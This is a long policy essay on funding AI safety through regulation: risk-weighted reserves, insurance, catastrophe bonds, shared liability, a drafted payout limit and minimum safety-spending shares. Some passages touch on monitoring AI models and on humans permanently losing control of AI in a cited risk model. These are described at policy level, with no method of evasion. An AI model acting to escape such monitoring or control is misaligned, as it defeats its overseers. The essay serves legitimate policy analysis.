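Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) starts from the danger a model poses and ignores revenue. His framework covers models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell. It gives each model three scores.

"Effective compute-at-risk" is a rough estimate of how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

effective compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

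Here *C* is the effective computing power used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). *A* is the model's autonomy, from 0 for a system that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry so far. *R* is its reach relative to the most widely used model, also from 0 to 1.

Mehta gives the example of an invented research assistant called Model X, whose training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has broad access to tools and a lasting memory, so he sets *A* at 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can write to a software pipeline that feeds other systems, so he sets *R* at 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. However, the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so *A* could be as high as 0.85 and *R* as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these high values, which give 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25,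 or about 6.4 × 10²⁵. The incomplete disclosure therefore puts the model in his strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵.

The second score counts hours of red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its faults. Mehta multiplies each group's hours by one weight for its independence from the developer and another for its access to the model.

| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
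| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum in the strictest tier is 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The developer's own team would need another 1,373 hours to reach it, while the national institute would need only 412 if it had full access. This gives the developer a good reason to grant outside testers full access. But 1,373 hours is only about eight months' work for one person, which is very little for a company that spends $30bn a year on research and development. Mehta's thresholds are illustrative, and a real minimum would have to be far higher. Hours also measure effort rather than safety. Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model may still be dangerous, but says that an untested one is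 certainly less well understood.

The third is an "alignment robustness score" from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and uses its tools with restraint when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because its refusals become less reliable on long tasks.

The resulting requirements, which Mehta calls buffers, are operational controls. Model X's developer would have to restrict the model's network connections, stop it from writing to the software pipeline until an independent audit, add no users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation. The framework does not restrict payouts, so the developer could pay a dividend the same day. For a model that is dangerous now, these controls seem more useful than a reserve, which would not stop the model from acting.

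Neither Mehta nor Chatwell proposes it, but a legislator could still use the scores to set a reserve. For example, a developer might have to hold 20% of revenue for a model in the strictest tier until the model met both minimums, and 10% afterwards. Meeting them would free $6bn at the example developer. The size of the reserve would then depend heavily on scores that nobody has yet tried out, and developers would have a strong incentive to game them. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables and outside audits as remedies.

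His scale for autonomy would also need changing. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous as any before it, *A* for Model X would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its score would halve, even though Model X had not changed. A reserve tied to that score would shrink as the industry's systems became more dangerous. Mehta partly offsets this with a separate adjustment that tightens requirements for everyone when the leading developers' capabilities are rising quickly.

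### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Mehta models his framework on the Basel rules for banks, but he acknowledges that the comparison has limits. An auditor can check a bank's equity against the rest of its accounts because equity must equal assets minus debts, but no such equation exists for what an AI model can do.

Banks also face lenders and trading partners who constantly reassess each bank's risk and charge it accordingly. Mehta sees no equivalent for AI developers. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so its investors can do some of this, but they presumably care much more about its growth than about harm to outsiders that the company could never pay for.

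Another difference is that lending booms build up over years, while AI capabilities can change within weeks or a few quarters. Banks can get a year's notice of a higher countercyclical buffer. An AI developer given that much notice might replace the model in question before the new requirement took effect.

The most serious gap is that AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. If banks' buffers fail, a central bank can lend them money to stop the crisis from spreading. No comparable tool exists for a dangerous AI system that has already spread, so precautions taken beforehand matter more. Any reserve, however large, would also have limited use because money cannot reverse some of the harms.

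Mehta himself also warns that, with so many of the conditions missing, his ratios and tiers could look rigorous without being so and falsely reassure people. He answers that he borrows the function of the bank rules and treats the scores as estimates for a voluntary pilot to test and correct. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it would be a weak one for a law that used the same scores to lock up billions of dollars.

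### Insurance instead of a reserve

With compulsory insurance, a developer would pay a yearly premium and the insurer would pay for the harm. This ties up much less of the developer's money and gives an outsider a financial interest in judging the risk correctly.

Insurers currently offer far too little cover, though. OpenAI has reportedly arranged up to $300m, according to CSIS, half the smallest reserve in Chatwell's table. Specialist AI insurers offer at most $25m to $50m per customer. Insurers usually rely on losses being mostly unrelated, so that many customers' premiums pay for the losses of a few, but a single fault in a popular model could cause thousands of losses at once. Insurers also cannot see how their customers use AI, and past losses are little help in setting a price. Those losses range from C$812 for a false answer by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5bn for Anthropic's copyright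 settlement, which the company agreed to pay out of its own funds.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these worries will prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should develop, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary claims, but the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and is not much of a guide to insuring catastrophes.

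Investors might provide some of the missing cover. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, in which investors would put money into a separate legal entity and receive a yearly return from the developer. If a defined disaster happened, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that in addition for taking the risk, so the developer would pay 10–14% of the sum covered each year. A regulator could make such cover a condition of a developer's licence.

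At those prices, $12bn of cover would cost $1.2bn to $1.7bn a year, about the same as the $1.32bn in lost earnings from a $12bn reserve. The bonds would be the better deal for the developer, because in a disaster the investors would lose the $12bn. For the same reason, the developer would have less incentive to be careful, so Reti and Weil propose charging more to developers that score badly on an independent safety index. The market is also far too small to provide $12bn of cover. Reti and Weil expect it to start at $350m to $500m for five developers together and perhaps reach $3bn to $5bn within years.

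Weil and Arnold argue that even if insurance is compulsory, premiums will not track the risk unless courts hold developers responsible for harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make developers liable regardless of fault if, for instance, an advanced model killed 100 people or caused more than $1bn of property damage. The bill doesn't require developers to hold a reserve or buy insurance, so a developer that loses in court might be unable to pay the victims.

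It is also unclear whether insurers would make developers any safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work CSIS summarises, found that cyber insurers competed on price, set shallow security requirements and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks. In a reply, the Institute for Law & AI is more hopeful about insurers' influence, but it too calls for policymakers to intervene.

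Some developers may end up insuring themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to insure its own risks. CSIS objects that a captive only divides up the company's own balance sheet and adds nothing to the insurance market. For a legislator who wants a safety reserve, however, a captive is close to what the law would require, and the legal form already exists.

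The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory AI insurance modelled on nuclear power's. In the United States, each nuclear operator covers a first layer of damage, the whole industry pays for a second, and the government backs both. A July 2026 report by insurers, brokers and AI researchers, described by CSIS, sketches an AI version with a private first layer of about $500m and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar three-layer structure. The comparison has limits, because the US has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places under one regulator, while thousands of businesses use each major AI model. Still, it suggests that a reserve meant to pay for harm could be fairly small if other layers sat above it. The $500m layer is less than 1% of the example developer's revenue.

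### Making developers cover one another

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes shared residual liability, under which all the other leading developers would have to cover any damages that the responsible developer cannot pay. Friedman models it on the US state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Friedman points out that US deposit insurance uses a similar method to charge banks.

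Suppose a rival of the example developer causes $125bn of damage but can pay only $50bn, leaving the other developers to cover the remaining $75bn. If the formula gives the example developer a 20% share, it owes $15bn, twice its reserve, for a disaster it did not cause. It would have good reason to watch its rivals, share safety tools with them and insist on common standards. The model bill would also make developers liable together, but only those that contributed to the AI model in question, so an unconnected rival would owe nothing.

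Developers might take more risks if others shared the cost. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make the others pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. But he warns that a developer's failure could interrupt important safety work and let less careful companies buy its staff and technology. The law could instead make the others pay only the costs above a fixed sum, and treat their payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

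Shared liability leaves every developer's money free until a disaster happens, and it can draw on much larger sums than a reserve. But the money may not be there when victims need it, because a disaster caused by one AI company would probably drag down the share prices of all of them just as they had to raise billions in compensation. A reserve in government bonds would hold its value much better. Friedman designed his scheme to supplement other measures such as insurance, so a law could require both shared liability and reserves. Each developer's reserve would then have to allow for its share of the cost of a rival's disaster as well as the cost of its own.

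## Writing a staged payout limit for an AI developer

Lawmakers could adapt the bank ladder to AI developers, but they would have to specify where a developer's retained profit goes. A bank's retained profit adds to its capital even if the bank lends the money out the next day, whereas a developer that spends its retained profit on chips adds nothing to its safety reserve.

No US federal bill appears to contain such a limit. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that a bill the senator announced in June 2026 would instead give the government half the shares of AI businesses. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that in September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a federal charter for companies that build advanced AI. A charter would be a natural place for a payout limit, since Ofwat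 put its dividend condition in the water companies' licences. Calls to limit AI companies' buybacks in favour of safety research seem to be passing remarks in online discussions, with no figures or legal text.

### The draft rule

The following draft is new, not taken from a bill or published proposal. It mostly follows the US version of the bank ladder, set out in *Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. For the largest banks, the US rule defines each band as a quarter of the bank's own required buffer, so the same bands can work for a reserve in dollars.

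1. **Scope.** The rule covers a developer together with every company in its group.
2. **Payouts.** These are dividends, buybacks, tender offers that the company pays for, discretionary cash bonuses to directors and senior executives, loans to owners, and any other transfer to an owner on better than market terms.
3. **Earnings.** These are the after-tax operating profit for the last audited year, before any payouts.
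4. **Limit.** Until its reserve is full, the developer may pay out only the share of earnings in the table below.
5. **Retained earnings.** The share that the developer must keep goes into the reserve until the reserve is full, even in a year without payouts. The developer may not pay its owners from the reserve.
6. **Losses.** A developer that has no earnings and whose reserve is not full may make no net payout.
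7. **New capital.** With the regulator's consent, a developer may exceed its limit by the amount it raises from investors for that purpose.
8. **Timing.** The developer checks its reserve at the end of every quarter. A fall into a lower band takes effect at once, while a rise into a higher one waits for the next annual accounts. A full reserve ends the limit at once.

| How full the reserve is | Share of earnings the developer must keep | Share it may pay out |
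| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Above 25%, to 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Above 50%, to 75% | 60% | 40% |
| Above 75%, but not full | 40% | 60% |
| Full | 0% | no limit |

### What counts as a payout

A limit on dividends alone would leave out most of the money companies pay to shareholders. American Compass' *Discourage Financial Engineering*, which argues against buybacks in general, reports that American companies spend over $1tn a year on them, which is more than they pay in dividends. Like the US bank rule, the limit should cover new obligations to make payouts as well as the payouts themselves. Otherwise a developer could sign a large buyback contract while its reserve was full and carry it out after a more dangerous model had raised the requirement.

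Deciding which bonuses to count is harder. The Basel Committee counts discretionary bonuses to staff in general, while the US rule counts only those to executive officers. A developer that could not pay bonuses might lose researchers, including safety researchers, to its rivals. The draft therefore stays close to the US rule by counting only bonuses to directors and senior executives. They could respond by taking more of their pay as salary, which the draft does not restrict. Shares given to staff do not count either, because they use none of the company's cash, but buying those shares back later would count.

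A loan to an owner counts toward the payout limit on the day the company makes it and is subtracted from the total when the owner repays it. Without this clause, a founder could borrow from the company every year and never repay the loans.

The catch-all for transfers on better-than-market terms covers cases like Thames Water's, where most of the disputed payment consisted of tax losses. AI developers often buy chips or computing capacity from their own shareholders. If a developer paid a shareholder $5bn for capacity worth $4bn, the extra $1bn would be a payout. This clause would probably cause the most disputes. Chips are scarce and the contracts are large and unusual, so there may be no clear market price.

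For a group like Alphabet, the draft covers payouts by the whole group, not just its AI business. The Basel Committee applies its staged payout limits to the whole banking group and lets national supervisors add limits on individual companies within it. Sanders's June bill would require companies to separate their AI and non-AI businesses, and would take shares only in the AI part. That seems a poor model for a payout limit, since a parent could make its AI business look unprofitable while paying dividends from advertising. Covering the whole group would avoid this and need not be very harsh, because a rich parent could pay the missing money into the reserve and resume dividends the next quarter.

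### Measuring earnings

The draft uses operating profit because that measure leaves out accounting adjustments like the $94bn one in Anthropic's 2026 results. Anthropic would still have had no earnings to pay out in the first nine months of that year, because it made an operating loss too. Cash flow would be a worse measure, because a developer whose customers pay in advance can have cash coming in while it is losing money on the service it owes them.

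Operating profit also has a drawback, because safety spending reduces it. If the example developer spent another $1bn on safety, its operating profit would fall from $5bn to $4bn, and at a 40% limit its maximum payout would fall from $2bn to $1.6bn. Lawmakers could avoid this by adding the extra $1bn back to operating profit and counting it towards the share that the developer must keep. The reserve would then fill more slowly, but the developer would do more safety work in the meantime.

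The period used to calculate a payout limit can change the limit substantially. US banks calculate theirs each quarter, based on the previous four quarters. Until 2020, regulators generally took the income from those four quarters and subtracted the payouts the bank had already made, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Changes to eligible retained income*. A bank that had earned $10bn and paid out $9.5bn therefore had $500m left. If its capital fell just below the top of its buffer, it could pay out 60% of that, or $300m. Since March 2020, such a bank may use its average quarterly income instead if that is higher. In this example the average is $2.5bn, so the bank could pay out $1.5bn in the quarter. The NewsLINK Group (2020) explains that regulators wanted the limits to tighten more gradually, so that banks would keep lending under stress.

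The US formula would be too loose for the example developer, however. Suppose the developer earns $1.25bn every quarter, made no payouts in the previous year and stays in the 40% band. In the first quarter it could pay 40% of $5bn, or $2bn. In the second it could pay 40% of the remaining $3bn, or $1.2bn. The limit would be $720m in the third quarter and $500m in the fourth. The developer could therefore pay out $4.42bn over the year, or 88% of its earnings, even though it was supposed to keep 60%. The draft avoids this by applying one limit to the whole year.

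### The example developer under the draft rule

The example developer needs a reserve of $12bn, the minimum that Chatwell's top tier would require. It holds $7.5bn, so its reserve is 62.5% full. It must keep 60% of its $5bn earnings and may pay out the other $2bn. The $3bn it keeps raises the reserve to $10.5bn, which is 87.5% of the requirement.

| Change to the example | How full the reserve is | Most it may pay out |
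| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.5% | $2bn |
| Reserve is $10.8bn | 90% | $3bn |
| Loss of $5bn | 62.5% | nothing |
| Riskier model raises the requirement to $21bn | 36% | $1bn |
| Safer model lowers the requirement to $6bn | 125% | no limit |

With a reserve of $10.8bn, the developer could pay out more than the $3bn in the table. The reserve is only $1.2bn short, so the developer could add that amount, wait for the end of the quarter and then pay out the other $3.8bn of its earnings. The rule should allow this, since the aim is to fill the reserve.

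The same choice exists at 62.5%. The developer could pay out $2bn now, or it could put $4.5bn into the reserve and pay out only $500m. In the second year, it could pay out $3.5bn in the first case and $5bn in the second. Owners would receive $5.5bn over the two years either way, so the bands affect only the timing. The lasting cost to owners is the $495m a year in earnings lost by holding another $4.5bn in the reserve, at the rates of return assumed earlier.

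A loss can affect payouts beyond the year it happens. Suppose the developer loses $5bn and takes that year's $3bn of safety spending from the reserve, if the law allows it. The reserve drops to $4.5bn, or 37.5% of the requirement. If earnings recover to $5bn the next year, the developer may pay out only $1bn and must put the other $4bn into the reserve.

If outside investors buy $1bn of shares from staff in a tender offer, the company pays nothing and its limit remains $2bn. If the company pays for the offer itself, it has $1bn left for dividends and other payouts. The company could also sell $1bn of new shares to investors and use the proceeds to buy shares from staff. Clause 7 permits this because the company ends up with the same cash as if the investors had bought directly from staff. The new money must be raised for that purpose, because a limit that subtracted all new capital from payouts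 would have had no effect on Anthropic in the year it received about $91.6bn from its public offering.

The safety incentive is in the last two rows of the table. A developer could remove the limit by saving another $4.5bn or by making its model verifiable enough to need a smaller reserve. It would also have to consider the effect on its dividend before releasing a riskier model. The incentive depends on a regulator sorting models into the right tiers, which nobody has yet shown how to do reliably.

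### Companies that pay nothing, and owners who sell

A limit on payouts has no effect on a company that makes none, and this objection is largely correct for Anthropic. The limit might still be easier to pass before the younger developers' shareholders come to depend on payouts. Clause 5 also requires a profitable developer to fill its reserve whether or not it wants to pay a dividend. But a developer without earnings would not have to contribute, and a growing company can easily use up its earnings, for example by renting more computing capacity.

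Lawmakers could close that gap with a minimum yearly deposit based on revenue. A minimum of 2% of revenue would require the example developer to deposit at least $1.2bn a year, enough to make up its shortfall in under four years even if it never made a profit. With this minimum, the rule would regulate the company's spending much more than its payouts.

A payout limit doesn't stop investors from taking their return by selling shares, as Anthropic's founders did. It should lower the price they get, because buyers pay for the prospect of future payouts, but the effect is probably small, since the bands in the draft only delay the money. A more direct rule would bar directors and executives from selling shares while the reserve is, say, less than half full. This would give the people who run a developer a strong personal reason to fill it. It would also restrict what individuals do with their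 own property, although many companies already forbid their executives to sell at certain times.

### Where the retained money goes

A developer may spend the money it does not pay out on building more capable models, so a payout limit could make things worse if safety researchers are right about the dangers of those models. Evidence from banks supports this worry. *System-wide Dividend Restrictions* (Ampudia, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) found that after the ECB's request in March 2020, euro area banks that paid no dividends increased their lending by 5% more than banks that did pay. The retained money helped expand the banks' main business, as the ECB intended, but an AI developer's main business is the source of the risk.

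Without clause 5, the example developer could pay out $2bn, spend the other $3bn on chips and end the year with the same $7.5bn reserve. It could do this every year, paying dividends indefinitely without ever filling the reserve. Clause 5 prevents this by putting the $3bn into the reserve.

That answers the objection only in part. Once the reserve is full, the developer can spend all its later earnings on chips. The draft would also let it cut its ordinary safety budget to make up for the money it had to set aside. Government bonds in a reserve pay for safety work only when the developer runs short of money.

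### The effect on the cost of capital

If investors dislike a payout limit, a developer's share price falls and it has to sell more shares to raise the same sum. The best evidence again comes from banks in 2020. *Evaluating the impact of dividend restrictions on euro area bank valuations* (Andreeva, Bochmann and colleagues, 2021) compares the shares of euro area banks with those of non-financial companies over the four weeks around the ECB's request, and estimates that the request lowered bank share prices by about 7%. After a fall of that size, a company would have to sell about 7.5% more shares to raise the same amount.

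Most of this loss came from uncertainty. The researchers found that the delay in dividends explained about 2.7 percentage points of the fall in bank shares during the first week, while investors' greater doubt about later dividends explained almost 5 points. The ECB reduced that doubt in December 2020 by announcing that it intended to end the restriction the following September, unless conditions got much worse. The draft's fixed bands and automatic reopening should help in the same way, although a developer would still not know when a regulator might judge its models riskier and raise the requirement.

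The price fall was also concentrated in dividend-paying banks whose expected profits were below what investors required. Shares of more profitable dividend payers did no worse than those of banks that weren't going to pay dividends anyway. Investors presumably don't mind leaving money in a company that can earn a good return on it.

Ampudia and colleagues found that the effect also tended to reverse once the ECB lifted the restriction. By early 2022, analysts' forecasts of bank dividends had returned to their March 2020 level, which suggests that investors saw the restriction as a delay rather than a permanent loss.

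The Federal Reserve restricted payouts by large US banks in June 2020, when it published their stress test results. Marsh (2022), in *Supervisory Stringency, Payout Restrictions, and Bank Equity Prices*, found that these banks' shares then did persistently worse than expected. He attributes this mainly to investors' fear of stricter supervision. In a companion article, he describes the effect of the payout restrictions as minimal for most banks. The share price losses were smaller than those earlier research found when distressed banks cut payouts voluntarily.

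Lenders gained slightly while shareholders lost. Liberty Street Economics (2025), the New York Fed's research blog, reported that the yearly cost of insuring large banks' debt fell by three hundredths of a percentage point, relative to other financial firms, when the restrictions began, and rose by one hundredth after the Federal Reserve relaxed them. Andreeva and colleagues found no such change in Europe. People with claims against an AI developer would be in a similar position to lenders.

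Payout limits may also make owners more careful, because owners who cannot take money out of a company lose more if it fails. Fringuellotti and Kroen found that the US banks most exposed to the restrictions took less risk in their lending than other banks, and that this reversed when the restrictions ended. It is doubtful whether this effect would carry over to AI developers, whose owners hope for gains far larger than any dividend the rule might delay.

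For a young developer, the effect on the share price would probably be well below 7%. According to the ECB (2023), threats to dividends hurt bank shares more than they hurt growth stocks, whose investors expect the company to reinvest its profits and pay them much later. But all these studies concern short-lived measures or threats at banks. Nobody has tested a permanent limit on companies that need to raise tens of billions of dollars from investors, and for them even a small rise in the cost of capital would be expensive.

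### A ban, a ladder or a matching rule

A simpler rule would ban all payouts until the reserve was full. A matching rule would require a developer to put a dollar of new money into safety for every dollar it paid out. The table compares the example developer's first-year results if it pays its owners as much as each rule allows.

| Rule | Paid to owners | Added to the reserve | New safety spending |
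| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban until the reserve is full | $0.5bn | $4.5bn | none |
| Ladder | $2bn | $3bn | none |
| Dollar-for-dollar matching | $2.5bn | none | $2.5bn |

The ban fills the reserve fastest, but a developer with $11.9bn couldn't pay out anything, while one with $12bn could pay out any amount. A small change in the requirement could stop a large dividend, the kind of uncertainty that worried bank investors in 2020. The ladder reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

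A ban makes more sense when the condition is something a developer has either done or not done, such as giving outside testers the access the law requires. There is no ratio to measure, and the company can end the ban by complying. A ban works less well if payouts depend on an evaluator's opinion that a model is safe. If $5bn depended on one opinion, the developer would look for a lenient evaluator, much as water companies dropped credit rating agencies that downgraded them.

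Matching is the only one of the three that pays for safety work directly. The match must count only new spending. The example developer already spends $3bn a year on safety. If that counted, the developer could pay out $3bn without spending any more on safety. A developer could also cut its safety budget before the rule took effect, then count restoring it as new spending. Lawmakers could prevent this by using the highest safety budget of the previous few years as the baseline.

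A staged payout limit would also need a list of qualifying work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, drew up such a list for a proposed tax credit, covering eight areas that include security, alignment, transparency and data privacy. A list this broad would suit a tax credit better than a matching rule aimed at preventing catastrophes, because a developer could meet the whole matching requirement with data privacy work alone.

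For owners, a full match works like a 100% tax on payouts, since each dollar they receive costs the company two. Under a gentler half match, the example developer could pay out $3.33bn and would have to spend $1.67bn on safety. At either rate, a developer that made no payouts would owe no match and could spend its whole profit on chips. The forum post *Reducing profit motivations in AI development* suggests taxing AI companies and giving the money to non-profit safety research. A tax on revenue or computing power would apply whether or not a developer paid its owners, and the developer could not spend the proceeds on its own models.

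Lawmakers could reasonably combine the ladder for the reserve with a ban for developers that break a clear safety duty. Matching seems better suited to companies such as Alphabet and Meta, which already pay their shareholders regularly and would find it awkward to stop.

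## Requiring a minimum share of spending on safety

Unlike a matching rule, a spending floor would apply even to developers that pay their owners nothing. No government is known to have set one for AI developers. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the voluntary accord six AI and chip companies signed with the White House in September 2026 doesn't contain one either.

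### The call for one third

The best-known proposal came in October 2023, when 25 researchers, including three winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The journal *Science* published their paper in May 2024.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They argue that safety problems need dedicated work because training bigger models can make them more capable but can't be relied on to solve those problems. Some aspects of reliability even get worse as models grow. Without breakthroughs, a careful developer has to choose between building an unsafe system and falling behind a rival that will. They also think that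 preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

These are good reasons to spend more, but none of them justifies one third in particular. The paper calls a third "comparable to" what companies spend on capabilities. That is true only if another third goes to capabilities and the rest to something else, such as turning models into products. If the other two thirds all go to capabilities, safety gets half as much as capabilities. The figure seems meant to show that safety is a priority, rather than to estimate how much money it needs.

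Some companies objected to the paper's wider demands for regulation, citing compliance costs and the risk of excessive liability, according to Insurance Journal. Stuart Russell, one of the 25, replied that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do.

The example developer spends $3bn on safety, so it is $7bn short of the $10bn that a one-third floor would require. It could move $7bn from its other research, which would fall by 26%, from $27bn to $20bn. If it added new money instead, the total budget would grow too, and so would the requirement. The amount it would have to add is

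(*r* × *B* − *S*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the required share, *B* the current budget and *S* current safety spending. With *r* at one third, this comes to $10.5bn, which would turn the developer's $5bn of earnings into a loss of $5.5bn. Most developers would presumably move money instead, so a floor this high would also slow capability research. People who think AI is advancing too fast would count that as a benefit.

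### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* describes this as 20% of the company's computing budget, a common description that makes the promise sound much larger than it was. The promised amount was fixed, while OpenAI's total computing power kept growing. If the total doubled every six months, the promised amount would be 5% of it after a year and 1.25% after two.

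OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), the company left the team with only 1–2% of its compute.

That clearly broke the promise if OpenAI owed the team the full 20% from the start. But if the company could hand it over gradually, it could always have said the rest was still to come. The promise had no yearly targets or outside check, and it depended on a team that management could close. A legal minimum would need to be calculated from a base that grows with the company, fall due each year, and bind the whole company rather than one department.

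### What developers devote to safety now

The clearest current figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. Gan, who reports the figure, notes that it relies on staff labelling the work as best they could. Anthropic would have to multiply that share by more than five to reach a third. Safety work also depends heavily on researchers' time, so its share of the budget could be higher or lower than 6%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote only that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks.

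In that September essay, Amodei called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. On November 30, Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Many of those already moved had worked on training models or running them for customers.

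The number of people is easier to check than a "substantial fraction", but it is a poor measure of spending. Moving 150 people who each cost $2m a year would shift $300m, or 1% of the example developer's research budget. The computing power they can use probably matters more.

OpenAI has described its measures mainly as new procedures and delays. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 18, 2026) says the company has paused internal training and held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the next stage. It also monitors every internal use of its leading models that involves tools. In August, it estimated that new safety monitoring required about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring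 adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

OpenAI also said that its pause had hurt it competitively and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If a spending floor bound every developer, each company would at least know the minimum its rivals had to spend.

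A spending minimum would not give developers credit for delaying a release. Amodei said that holding back models had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Sales lost to such delays do not appear in any safety budget, and they should not be counted, since a company could claim almost any figure for them. But a developer that has to meet the minimum may prefer to buy more safety research rather than delay a dangerous model, even when the delay would do more good, so regulators would still need the power to stop a release.

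### Revenue, research budget or computing power

Revenue is the easiest base to check, because auditors already examine it. But like Chatwell's reserve, a floor based on revenue would miss models that a company hasn't started selling. A floor of one sixth of revenue would be $10bn for the example developer, the same as one third of its research budget. Revenue can also jump quickly. At the same rate, Anthropic would have had to spend $765m on safety for all of 2025 and $2.8bn for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

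A research budget is closer to the source of the risk. Under a one-third floor, the developer must spend 50 cents on safety for each dollar of other research, so the floor works like a 50% charge on capability research. But companies have some freedom over which costs they record as research. If the example developer reclassified $6bn of model training as a cost of serving customers, its research budget would shrink to $24bn and its floor to $8bn.

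Requiring developers to reserve a share of their computing power for safety would directly address the complaint of OpenAI's former team. Gan points out that computing power is detectable and countable, and that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. They would find it much harder to tell safety research from capability research. The amount reserved would also grow with the company. In Gan's scenario, where computing power doubles every six months, the amount in a 5% share would double too. But a developer could meet the requirement by running huge experiments of little value, without hiring anyone who could design better ones.

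The research budget seems the best base of the three if it includes the cost of computing, because it then covers both people and machines. The law would have to define research and count all training of new models as part of it. It could add a smaller minimum for computing power, so that a well-staffed safety team does not have to wait for chips.

### How much a higher share might help

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much risk a developer could avoid by moving computing power into safety. The developer in his model starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% in serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. At every stage, people could permanently lose control of the AI, and safety knowledge reduces all later risk.

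Half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated computing, since a developer learns something just by studying the systems it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The speed of learning is 1 at a 5% share, 1.5 at 20%, and about 1.8 at one third. So a developer that raised safety's share nearly sevenfold would learn less than twice as fast. Gan assumed these diminishing returns rather than measuring them, but it would be surprising if safety research had none.

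The table gives his results for a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the developer changes nothing. He took this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate. In both alternatives, the extra computing comes from customers, who lose the same total value of service.

| Safety's share of computing | Chance of catastrophe |
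| --- | --- |
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% halfway through | 51% |

Safety work does more good early because it reduces all of the risk that follows. If the starting risk is 25%, the plan that concentrates safety work early lowers it to 14%. A legislator who accepted the model would therefore set a high minimum share now and lower it later, although rules are usually phased in gradually.

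The computing could also come from capability research, which would delay better models but give safety researchers more time before each one arrives. Which source is better to cut depends on the developer. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. At that level, Gan's model points towards cutting capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be low enough to change that conclusion. A floor based on the research budget would take most of the computing from capability research, while a floor based on all computing power would let the developer reduce the computing available to customers instead.

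Gan also asks whether a regulator can safely fix a share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. In his tests, a fixed share usually did almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge, coming within 0.15 percentage points for the smallest of the plans he compared. The exception was safety work that also makes models more capable. Such work costs customers less, so a better-informed regulator would have required more of it, and the fixed share left the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 points higher than necessary. In these cases, knowing which work had this side effect removed the loss, but knowing whether safety research was productive did not reduce it.

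The model assumes that a regulator can see exactly how a developer uses its computing power, which no regulator can do today. The percentages in the table depend on that assumption and on invented risk figures, so they don't justify choosing any particular rate. The finding about mixed work is more useful because it suggests that legislators should worry about the definition of safety spending at least as much as about the rate.

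### What counts as safety spending

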